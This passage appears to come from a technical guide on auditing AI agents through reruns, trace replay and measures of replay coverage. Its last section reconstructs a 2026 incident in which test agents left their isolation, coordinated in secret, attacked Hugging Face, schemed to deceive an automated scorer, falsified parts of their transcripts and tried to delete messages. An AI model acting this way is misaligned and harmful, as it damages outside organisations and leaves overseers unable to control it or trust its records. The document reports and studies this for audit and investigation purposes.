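The test covered 190 of the 200 planned groups of repeats because Khatchadourian excluded those with invalid records. Exact matching counts harmless differences, such as a reworded explanation in a request for human review, so the last row overstates how often the agents used different evidence.

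### Two runs that agree for different reasons

Suppose the auditor reruns the whole refund agent twice, in a test environment where no money moves.

| What the auditor compares | Run A | Run B | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refund €80 | Refund €80 | Yes |
| Set of tools | Order lookup, policy lookup | Order lookup, policy lookup | Yes |
| Order of tools | Order, then policy | Order, then policy | Yes |
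| Search terms | "late returns" | "broken kettle" | No |
| Evidence received | 30-day rule; staff may make exceptions | No matching policy | No |

Run A found a rule that allows the refund, while Run B proposed the same refund without finding any rule. If the shop later abolished exceptions, Run A would receive the new rule and might change its decision, but Run B would not receive it.

In all three repeats of one of Khatchadourian's cases, the Claude Sonnet 5 agent called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the case. In one repeat, its search for earlier fixes found nothing, but in the other two, it used different search terms and found an entry about 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation.

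Reruns can also log the same decision even when the agent skips an action in one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B handled one faulty record eight times, and the log lists the decision as an automatic fix every time. In seven runs the agent called the tool that applies the fix, but in the eighth it checked the fix but did not apply it. Because of the fault in the old software, it is unclear whether the model really made that decision in every run.

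In the older runs in *DFAH-Bench*, the repeats reached the same decision in 627 groups, but their tool calls differed in 122 of these. In 17 groups only the order changed, in 58 the agent called some tools a different number of times, and in 47 it used different tools. An auditor with limited time could start with the 47, particularly where some repeats left out a check or an action.

None of these comparisons can detect a step that is missing from every record. Khatchadourian took 48 runs that agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from every record, then tried deleting all the tool calls. Agreement stayed perfect because the same steps were missing from each record. Checking for tools that the task required exposed only half the deletions, while checking against a separate list kept by the program that ran the tools exposed all of them.

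### Whether a rerun has to be identical

In Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, the argument is that it is a mistake to start by asking whether two runs give identical output. An organisation should decide in advance which properties of a result matter, let the model vary in everything else, and check those properties before accepting the result. If π(y) stands for the properties of result y that matter to later steps, two results are equivalent when:

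π(y) = π(y′)

In one example, an agent adds a check on bank account numbers to a payment program. In the first run, it writes code that passes every test. In the second, it uses a software library that the organisation has not approved, so a check on the agent's output rejects the code. The third run produces differently structured code that passes, and the organisation can treat it as equivalent to the first run's code.

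For each accepted result, Mandl and colleagues would keep the starting state, the steps, the outcome of every check and the final state, together with the prompt, model version and settings. An auditor could then find out, without running the model again, why the organisation accepted the result. For the refund, the wording of the email could vary as long as the result passed the checks, which might be that the amount does not exceed the price paid, that the order belongs to the customer, and that an employee approved the exception.

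Xin and colleagues want identical output for a different purpose, which is to check a provider's work. If a server is deterministic, anyone with the same model, software and settings can rerun a request and compare the output bit for bit. This could give a customer a more independent check than a trace written by the provider. Mandl and colleagues accept deterministic serving as a useful addition, but point out that it leaves other sources of variation, such as changing tool results.

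The disagreement matters most when more than one decision would pass the checks. The shop's policy allows exceptions but does not require them, so paying and refusing could both be acceptable. Mandl and colleagues treat this as a question of robustness, and suggest tighter rules, several runs or human review where the stakes are high. A customer who was refused might reasonably ask whether another run would have paid her. She can't find out from the trace of the accepted result or from a deterministic rerun, which would produce the same refusal.

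For most refunds, a trace of the inputs, checks and approval seems the better choice, because it covers what an auditor is most likely to ask and does not depend on access to the old model. The approach relies on someone choosing the right properties. In the bank account example, the tests do not specify whether to accept lowercase letters, so two accepted programs could treat the same customer differently. Mandl and colleagues have not tested their proposal in practice.

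### What a matching rerun proves

If M3 ran in deterministic mode and a rerun exactly matches a long recorded answer, the auditor has good evidence that this model with these settings can produce that answer from the recorded input. A match on a one-word decision is weaker evidence, since many different inputs could lead to "approve".

In ordinary mode, a mismatch between a rerun and the record is weak evidence of tampering. Eight of the 1,000 answers about Feynman contained "New York City" at the point where the texts split. If one of those eight were the record in a dispute, more than 99% of reruns would not match it, even though the record was genuine.

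Reruns can show how consistently a model makes a decision, but three are too few. If runs are independent and the model proposes a refund in each with probability p, the chance that it proposes one in all k runs is pᵏ. A model that refuses one time in five would propose a refund in all three runs about half the time, since 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. To be 95% confident that the model refuses less than 5% of the time, the auditor would need 59 runs in which it always proposes a refund.

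Running a deterministic server 59 times with the same seed would give the same answer every time, however close the decision was. To learn how close it was, the auditor would have to vary the seed or examine the probabilities the model assigned. Varying the seed helps only if the software draws tokens at random.

Even 59 matching reruns wouldn't show what caused the decision. Each rerun gives the model the illness, the price and the policy together, so the auditor can't tell which of them mattered. To test whether the remark about the illness affected the decision, the auditor needs a what-if replay.

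A deterministic server makes such a test easier to interpret, because the batch no longer affects the result. But removing any sentence also slightly changes the numbers inside the model, and that alone might flip a close decision. The auditor should therefore try removing a sentence that ought not to matter, such as a greeting, and use many seeds for both tests. If removing the greeting changes the decision as often as removing the sentence about the illness does, the test has not shown that the illness was the reason for the refund.

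## SymTrace: replaying a recorded run and measuring how much can be replayed

A what-if replay gives a clear answer only if everything before the change stays the same. If the auditor deleted the remark about the illness and restarted the whole refund agent, M1 and M2 could come out differently too.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much restarted runs vary. They reran 54 successful runs by teams of AI agents on web tasks three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed. Luck can also turn a failure into a success. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and they failed because the pages they had read did not contain the weather data. In a restarted run, they still lacked the data but passed by guessing 30% from general knowledge. A developer who had changed something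 before that restart could easily have mistaken the pass for a successful repair.

Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to tell whether a repair fixed a failure or the new run succeeded by luck. It plays back a recorded run up to a chosen step, then lets the agents continue live.

### Recording the run and playing it back

While the agents work, SymTrace saves every request to a model or tool together with the response. For a model, this includes the messages, settings and tool descriptions. SymTrace then builds a graph of which events depended on which. In the refund run, M2 would depend on the order lookup. SymTrace saves the sequence of events separately because the graph may not show it. If the agent had requested the order and the policy at the same time, neither request would depend on the other, so the graph would not show which came first.

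SymTrace combines all this into a bundle:

S = (T, s₀, c, G, O, R)

T is the task, s₀ the starting state, c the configuration, G the graph, O the order of events, and R the recorded requests and responses. Playback then works like this:

1. SymTrace restarts the original program with the same task, starting state and configuration.
2. When the program sends a request to a model or tool, SymTrace holds it and compares it with the next record. The position in the run and the content must both match.
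3. If they match, SymTrace returns the recorded response and the program carries on. SymTrace also checks a fingerprint of the resulting event against the original.
4. If they differ, SymTrace stops and reports the difference. It doesn't search further down the record for a request that fits.
5. At the chosen step, SymTrace stops supplying recorded responses. It can add an instruction at this point, such as to check the returns policy again. From then on, every request goes to a live model or tool.

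Stopping at the first mismatch prevents the program from receiving a recorded response to a different request. If a new version of the refund program looked up a different order and still received the kettle's details, the rest of the replay would describe a run that could never have happened.

Chronicle, Chawla and Koul's recorder described earlier, has a looser check. It compares only how many times the program makes each named call, so it would not detect the program making the order lookup and the policy lookup in the reverse sequence. It also can't check calls that developers haven't marked, which run live during the replay.

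SymTrace's guarantee depends on four conditions. The code and configuration must be unchanged, and the program must always behave the same way given the same inputs. The record must contain every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run. The software must also check each request before answering it. A complete record is the hardest condition to meet, since one unrecorded clock reading would make the record incomplete.

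### How often the same failure came back

Luan and colleagues ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. For each failure, human annotators marked the earliest step where an error was visible in the trace, could have been corrected, and led to the failure.

Each failure was then tested with three complete reruns and three SymTrace replays, which switched from the recording to live execution at the marked step. An AI judge decided whether the original failure had recurred. A different failure on the same task did not count.

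Let zᵢₐ be 1 if attempt a reproduced the failure in case i, and 0 if it did not. With N cases, the two measures are:

rep₁ = (1 / 3N) × Σᵢ (zᵢ₁ + zᵢ₂ + zᵢ₃)

rep₃ = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (zᵢ₁ × zᵢ₂ × zᵢ₃)

rep₁ is the share of all attempts that reproduced the failure, and rep₃ is the share of cases in which all three attempts did. If four failures recurred three, three, two and zero times, rep₁ would be 8 ÷ 12, or 67%, and rep₃ would be 2 ÷ 4, or 50%.

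| | Complete rerun | SymTrace |
|---|---|---|
| rep₁ | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| rep₃ | 41.42% | 52.43% |

The failure recurred every time in 281 of the 536 cases with SymTrace, compared with 222 with complete reruns. SymTrace was clearly better, but nearly half of the failures still did not recur reliably with it.

### Why exact playback did not bring back every failure

The playback itself worked perfectly. In all 1,608 attempts, the events before the marked step matched the original, 6,159 events in total. That is fewer than four events per attempt, however, because the annotators often marked a step near the start. In 381 of the 536 cases, SymTrace played back only two or three events, and the agents did everything else live. The more it played back, the larger its advantage over a complete rerun:

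| Events played back | Gain in rep₁ (percentage points) | Gain in rep₃ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 9.80 | 6.82 |
| 4–8 | 17.76 | 18.69 |
| 9 or more | 25.69 | 27.08 |

The marked step also ran live, so the model's output could differ there. On one task, three attempts began with identical events but ended with three different unsupported answers, even at a temperature of zero. Responses from outside services also changed, as when Wikipedia returned a normal response in one original run but an error for too many requests in the replay.

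Luan and colleagues checked 72 of the judge's decisions and found five clear errors. In all five, the judge missed a failure that had recurred, so the true recurrence rates are probably slightly higher.

A recorded response also can't restore changes the original run made in the outside world. If the auditor plays back the refund run in a fresh test environment and goes live just after the payment, the program will have a receipt, but the test payment service will have no record of a refund. If the agent then checked the refund's status, it would find nothing, which could not have happened in the original run. To avoid this, the auditor would have to repeat the payment in the test environment or restore a saved copy of the service. Luan and colleagues did not exclude runs with this problem, so it may explain some of the failures that did not recur.

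### Four meanings of replay coverage

SymTrace's replay coverage is 100% if the term means the share of replayed events that matched, and 80.78% if it means the share of attempts that reproduced the failure. "Replay coverage" can mean at least four things, including these two.

Suppose the refund agent's recorder saved seven of its eight exchanges with the outside and missed the order lookup.

| Measure | What it counts | Refund run |
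|---|---|---|
| Recorded share | Outside exchanges that are in the record | 7 of 8, or 87.5% |
| Unbroken length | Exchanges that play back before the first gap | 1 of 8, or 12.5% |
| Outcome recurrence | Replays that end the same way as the original | 60%, if 6 of 10 attempts end in an €80 refund |
| Answerable questions | What-if questions that the record can settle | 2 of 4, or 50%, for the questions discussed below |

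The unbroken length is short because playback stops after M1, when the program requests the order and SymTrace has no recorded result to return. If the recorder had missed the email instead, the recorded share would still be 87.5%, but the unbroken length would rise to 87.5% as well.

This gap may be repairable. The program included the order in its input to M2, so someone could copy its details from that input, and all eight exchanges would then play back. The repair would fail if the program also used something from the database's response that it never passed to the model, such as an internal payment reference.

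### How much of a run plays back

Like trace coverage, the recorded share can be calculated only if someone knows how many exchanges took place. It also counts an exchange as recorded even if the record has too little detail to use. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares several existing formats for agent traces and concludes that none keeps enough structured content to resend the original requests word for word. It proposes a format that uses OpenTelemetry's conventions but stores the complete messages, tool descriptions and settings for each model call.

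For a set of runs, the equivalent of unbroken length is the share of runs that replay to the end. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) re-executed the commands from a coding agent's recorded runs in a fresh copy of the environment and compared each result with the record. Even after they masked harmless differences such as timestamps and temporary file names, only 70 of 94 runs matched all the way through. The remaining 24 had printed other values that change from one execution to the next.

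SymTrace would have avoided this difficulty, because it returns the recorded output instead of running the command again. But Shen and colleagues also wanted the files, so that the agent could continue working on them, and running the commands was the only way to get those files.

### What counts as the same result

The share of outcomes that recur depends on what has to match. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, shopping, payment and music apps. They reran the agent's recorded code twice for each run and counted a match only if both attempts agreed with the original. They then repeated the test with the random-number generator reset before every step.

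| What had to match | Runs matched, original settings | Runs matched, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

The strict comparison with the original settings rejected 25 runs because the text of a login token's expiry had changed. For 24 of these, Liu and Lu found that the rest of the code still produced the same database changes and test results. They could not finish replaying the remaining run in time.

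The loosest comparison, however, accepted four runs that had left different data in the phone app's database. Two replays could also pass every check and still not be interchangeable. Liu and Lu took one pair that had passed and made the same password-reset request in each. The requests returned the same response but stored different data, because the random-number generators were at different positions. This difference would not matter to an auditor who only wanted to know what the agent had done, but it could affect a what-if replay that continued from there.

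Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, give partial credit for a near match. They turn real users' coding sessions into test tasks, which means rebuilding the files and software that each user had at the start. To test a rebuilt setup, they run the recorded tool calls again in order. An AI judge scores how well each new result agrees with the recorded one, from 0 to 1, and the replay score is the average:

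replay score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) ÷ n

Here mₜ is the score for call t, and n is the number of calls the judge scored. The mean replay score was 0.9175, and human reviewers accepted 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces.

An average can hide one serious mismatch. A run with eleven perfect matches and one complete failure would also score about 0.917, even if the failed call was the payment. When a call scores badly, Trace2Eval's agents adjust the rebuilt files or software and try again, so the final score shows how well someone could reconstruct the user's setup, not how complete the original trace was.

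*BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes software that turns sensor readings from buildings into test questions for agents. The paper uses "replay" for three operations, none of which involves a model making a new decision.

- Selection replay chooses the questions again from the same data and checks that the same ones come out in the same order.
- Artifact replay recomputes the tool results and the correct answers from the sensor readings.
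- Trajectory rescoring applies the scoring program again to stored runs.

Rescoring is closest to an auditor's work. The auditor could use it to check a stored refund run against the shop's rules again, without running the agent, and confirm the original verdict. Rescoring needs the whole run, not just the final answer. Kim and Lee examined 216 failed runs, of which 123 had passed the check on the final answer. In 202 of the 216, the linked records revealed failures that the final answer did not, such as an agent reading the wrong sensor.

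### Which what-if questions a record can answer

*RagHarnessDebugger* (Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues, 2026) accepts a what-if replay only if the records contain everything the alternative decision depends on. If the alternative needs a model response that nobody recorded, the replay cannot answer the question.

They built their debugger for software that answers questions about contracts and then tries to correct its own answers. The debugger requires four kinds of record:

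- every model request, tied to its exact response
- every candidate answer, with the evidence behind it
- the answer the software selected, saved before any later rule could overturn it
- a hash chain of events from the first search to the final answer

Saving the selected answer before later rules act on it lets researchers test those rules. The software had a veto that blocked a correction if an independent reading of the contract conflicted with it. Dechtiar and colleagues used only the stored answers to work out what would have happened without the veto. Across 800 runs, the veto had prevented 40 correct answers from becoming wrong and had blocked 25 valid corrections. If the software had saved only its final answers, this calculation would have required calling the models again.

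The same rule can be applied to the refund run, still without the order lookup. Suppose the auditor has four questions:

| What-if question | What it depends on | Can the record settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Would a €50 limit have blocked the payment? | The amount M3 proposed | Yes |
| Would a rule requiring two approvals have held it back? | The approval record | Yes |
| Would a check against the order database's price have blocked it? | The order lookup | No |
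| Would M3 have refused without the remark about the illness? | A new answer from the model | No |

Copying the order from M2's input would answer the question about the price and raise the share to 75%, but the question about the illness would still need new model calls.

The share also depends on which questions the auditor asks, so a shop could raise it by listing easy ones. A single run can test only some changes to the code. For example, a recording of an €80 refund can't show whether a limit works correctly at exactly €50. Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools in their six recorded incidents. No test based on those recordings could have detected 110 of them, because the recorded inputs either never reached the altered code or led to the same decision anyway.

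### Proposals for a standard measure

Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of replay coverage. In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who explains an agent's failure by replaying it should report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which runs continued from a restored state agree with a reference run, such as the original. The required rate would depend on the claim and would be set before the test. They found no such certificate reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

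Pakhomov and Nijkamp also showed why the reference run matters. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, restored each state five times and continued with a fixed program in place of a model. The five copies matched one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the random number sequence, so all five copies differed from the original in the same way. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

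The final test results were the same in every condition, so a measure based only on outcomes would have missed the error. SymTrace's fingerprints might miss it too, because they cover only recorded events, not everything inside the program. The proposal is still at an early stage, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied it to an agent driven by a model. They expect exact agreement may be impossible with hosted models.

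Liu and Lu recommend reporting several levels of comparison instead of labeling a run as either replayable or not. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that already makes this kind of distinction, with five replay modes that each have a stated guarantee. The mode names can be misleading, though. The "exact" mode doesn't run anything and only reports whether the record meets the conditions for an exact replay, such as a seed for every model call.

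The most informative report for the shop would give the recorded share, the location of the first gap and a list of what had to match. An auditor who read only "87.5% replay coverage" would probably not expect the replay to stop at the second step.

### Using replay to find the decisive step

Replay can also help to find the step at which a run went wrong. Shen and colleagues restart an agent many times from different points in a failed run and measure how often it still succeeds. If V(hₜ) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is:

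drop at step t = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

Suppose the auditor considers the €80 refund a mistake and restarts the agent 20 times from each of three points. The agent reaches an acceptable decision 16 times from just before the policy lookup, 15 times from just after it, and twice from just after M3. The policy lookup lowered the share of acceptable decisions by 0.05 and M3 lowered it by 0.65, so M3 is the decisive step.

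Measuring the chance of success at each point accounts for luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with luck by using a placebo. They tested how well 13 models could diagnose failures in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds and cancel orders. The diagnosing model picks one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action:

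causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five attempts with the new action and one of five with the original, the score is 60 percentage points. The highest-scoring model averaged 51.3 points over 62 failures, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them.

A successful repair does not prove that the chosen step was the cause. In the refund run, replacing the employee's approval with a refusal would stop the payment every time, even though the mistake was in M3. Canale and Soulis accept this and treat their score as a measure of effective repairs.

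Luan and colleagues also found evidence that it matters where someone intervenes. SymTrace repaired 20.15% of the 536 failures by adding one instruction at a step that showed signs of trouble. A general instruction at a random step repaired 3.73%, and three complete reruns repaired 6.90%. The instructions at the suspicious steps also described the specific problem, so the experiment can't separate the effect of where an instruction was added from the effect of what it said.

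### Predicting which steps are worth replaying

Testing every step takes many replays, because each change tried at each step has to be repeated. A run of 50 steps, with three changes per step and 20 repetitions of each change, would need 3,000 replays. Shen and colleagues tested only selected steps and still needed an average of 331 restarts per failed run.

*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, June 2026) describes a method for predicting which events are worth replaying. The researchers first removed events from recorded runs and replayed the runs to measure how much each removal changed the result. They then trained a small statistical model to predict those effects from 13 features of the trace, such as how many other events an event was connected to, whether it was stored in memory and how uncertain the agent seemed. On kinds of trace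 not used in training, the model's top five picks included 93% of the events that replay would have marked as important, compared with 73% for an earlier, simpler version. Neither version replays anything when it makes a prediction.

The prediction takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so an investigator could use it to choose which replays to run when the number is limited. The 93% may not hold for agents in commercial use, because most of the traces came from converted sets of exam-style questions and the replays always gave the same result when repeated. The method also learned only the effects of removing an event, which can differ from the effects of correcting one.

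### What results on Who&When measure

Most published comparisons use the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each run is labeled with the earliest step whose error caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines step accuracy as the probability of naming exactly that step. The 126 runs by automatically generated teams average 8.7 steps. The 58 by hand-built teams average 51.6, which makes the faulty step much harder to identify.

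*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original results separately for the two parts. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) reports the strongest recent results here, using a language model that works from a graph of how the agents influenced one another. Cha and colleagues also trained a version of their method on the benchmark, using only simple features of the text and the position of each step.

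| Method | Generated teams | Hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Original results | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Cha and colleagues, no language model | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs*, with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

Accuracy has more than doubled on both parts, but the best method still identifies the wrong step in most of the long runs. The comparison is also uneven, because Cha and colleagues trained their method on one portion of the benchmark and tested it on another, while the language models were not trained on the benchmark.

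Some methods may score well by learning where the labels usually are. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests of this kind. In their own benchmark, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. *Structural Baselines Matter* therefore reports how much a method improves on a guess based only on position.

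A label can also mark a real mistake that made no difference. Shen and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in 47 failed coding runs. Only seven of the 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the named steps directly, and the chance of success did not fall at 64 of them. GPT-6 Astra also found mistakes in eight of ten runs that had succeeded.

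The models may have read the traces correctly, because they had to find the first mistake, and an agent can recover from a mistake. The measured drops are also uncertain, because only 13 of the 47 runs had the full number of restarts on both sides of the largest drop. Still, restarting the agent at the point indicated by the measurements raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting it at the step a model had named lowered the rate slightly. An auditor can use a model's answer to choose which steps to replay first, but should not name the cause until the replays support it.

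## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: reconstructing what about 1,200 agents did

In July 2026, investigators had to work out what more than a thousand agents had done together, using records that had gaps and without being able to run the main model again. By contrast, researchers who test replay methods usually study one failed run at a time, with every step on record.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, each agent is given a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards and launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep each one isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a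 way to leave messages for one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the known weakness offers no way to reach the flag. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and that search led to the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. According to a Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

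### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but says the company did not know which model the agents used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

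On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led its staff to an ExploitGym run. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies could connect their records because the same identifiers appeared in both. OpenAI made its part public on 21 July.

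### What Hugging Face recovered from outside

Hugging Face published its full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters.

The records of these actions came from two places, Hugging Face's own platform logs and a server outside both companies that the agents had used as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that server and matched the commands in them with events in the platform's logs. Where the two sets of logs agree, the evidence is strong, because the agents controlled the outside server but Hugging Face kept the platform's logs.

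Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions, but the agents may have taken more. It retrieved only some of the logs from the outside server and had no separate count of what the agents did there, so nobody can calculate trace coverage from this figure. The figure is also a poor measure of harm because most of the actions failed, according to Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, then 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130 on the next four days. The peak, on 11 July, was 44% of the total. Messages between the agents, which OpenAI's systems stored separately, also peaked that day.

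### What the investigators had inside OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their report on 26 August. They had two main sets of records:

- A copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and the investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.
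- About 1,300 transcripts, each of which is the trace of one agent's run, including its full written reasoning.

| | Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | Platform logs and some of the agents' logs | Message board and transcripts |
| Amount | About 17,600 actions | Over 70,000 messages and files; about 1,300 transcripts |
| Period | 9–13 July | Mostly 7–13 July |
| Number of agents | Summary refers to "the agent" | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 in the attack |
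| Model that read the records | GLM-5.2 | Mostly GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Main motive inferred | Stealing the test's solutions | Learning how the test was scored |

Wijk and colleagues linked each message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it, which let them follow an idea from one run to another. For example, the agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more of its budget left. The newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to the newcomer. An investigator who read only one of those nine transcripts would see the instruction but not its origin.

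### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. This was reasonable given its records, which showed that the agents had opened datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions.

The transcripts suggest a different main motive. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They held back because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of them seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how this scorer worked.

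The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so they could have passed without accessing Hugging Face. Hugging Face could not have discovered this false belief from a list of the agents' commands.

To compare motives, the investigators had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

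| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. The two motives are hard to separate because a record of another agent's run could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. Hugging Face's explanation therefore seems incomplete rather than wrong. OpenAI's report, published the same day as the investigators', is closer to Hugging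 Face's version. It describes agents that inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks.

Written reasoning can omit the real reason for an action, so the table alone would not be conclusive. But the agents' earlier behaviour also points to the scorer. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board concerned ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with the test.

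The transcripts also contain evidence of what the agents knew. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Hugging Face's logs could not have shown that these agents considered it, because an agent that decides against reporting an attack takes no action that a platform could log.

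### Estimating how much the transcripts contained

Wijk and colleagues estimated trace coverage without knowing how much had happened in total. They compared two records of the same events, the message board and the agents' transcripts. An agent wrote every message on the board, so a complete set of transcripts would include the action that posted each one.

They randomly selected 100 messages sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the point where each message was written.

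| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found a likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The first row gives an estimate of how much of the activity the transcripts contain, about 93%. Adding the second row gives an estimate of how much of it came from agents whose transcripts the investigators had, about 99%. They put the first figure at "a bit over 90%" and the second at "well over 95%". (Their detailed breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group, which would make 101, but one message hardly changes the estimate.)

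A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. If p is the share found and n is the size of the sample, a simple 95% error range is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For the exact actions, this gives 93%, with a range of 88% to 98%. The formula is inaccurate near 100%, so an exact calculation is better for the 99 messages with a likely agent, and it gives a range of 94.6% to almost 100%. The sample therefore supports "about 95% or more" but is slightly too small to establish "well over 95%" by itself.

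### How the first set of transcripts misled

By the end of their first visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, they sampled 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack, and matched only three of those 15 to an author in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six.

Fifteen messages are too few for a useful estimate. Three out of 15 is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 48%. OpenAI then drew a larger sample, picked out about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Because the search missed some matches, OpenAI put the true share at roughly 30%.

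A search for known signs of the attack had therefore missed at least two thirds of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and collected the ExploitGym transcripts in which either of the two models involved mentioned the message board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set. The rule worked better because it depended on where the agents had been, so nobody had to know in advance what suspicious behaviour would look like.

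The larger set of transcripts changed the investigators' understanding as well as their numbers. They learned that a word that kept appearing on the board was an agent's name, not a phase of a large project as they had thought. After the second visit, they still did not know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. With nearly all the transcripts, they could follow the large projects from start to finish and confirm that each name usually belonged to one agent.

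### What a sample of messages cannot detect

The comparison measures only activity that left a message on the board. It would miss any agent that read the board and worked without posting, and it gives more weight to agents that posted often. The 99% figure for messages therefore does not mean that the investigators had transcripts for 99% of the agents.

Some agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same software service. The investigators considered this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, and a sample from the main board can't show how much of that traffic is missing.

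The sample would also have missed any message that an agent deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights that would have made deletion fairly easy. The investigators found agents that tried to delete messages but none that succeeded, though they had no transcripts from the final days before the copy.

Sampling is a good way to estimate how complete a record is, but a poor way to find rare, important messages in it. If one message in 1,000 revealed something especially serious, the chance that a sample of 100 would include no such message is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

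Finding a matching action does not prove that the rest of a transcript is accurate. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small parts that agents had falsified, so investigators also need records from a source that the agents cannot alter. Tamper-evident storage is not enough, because it would preserve false entries along with true ones.

### Rebuilding the missing times

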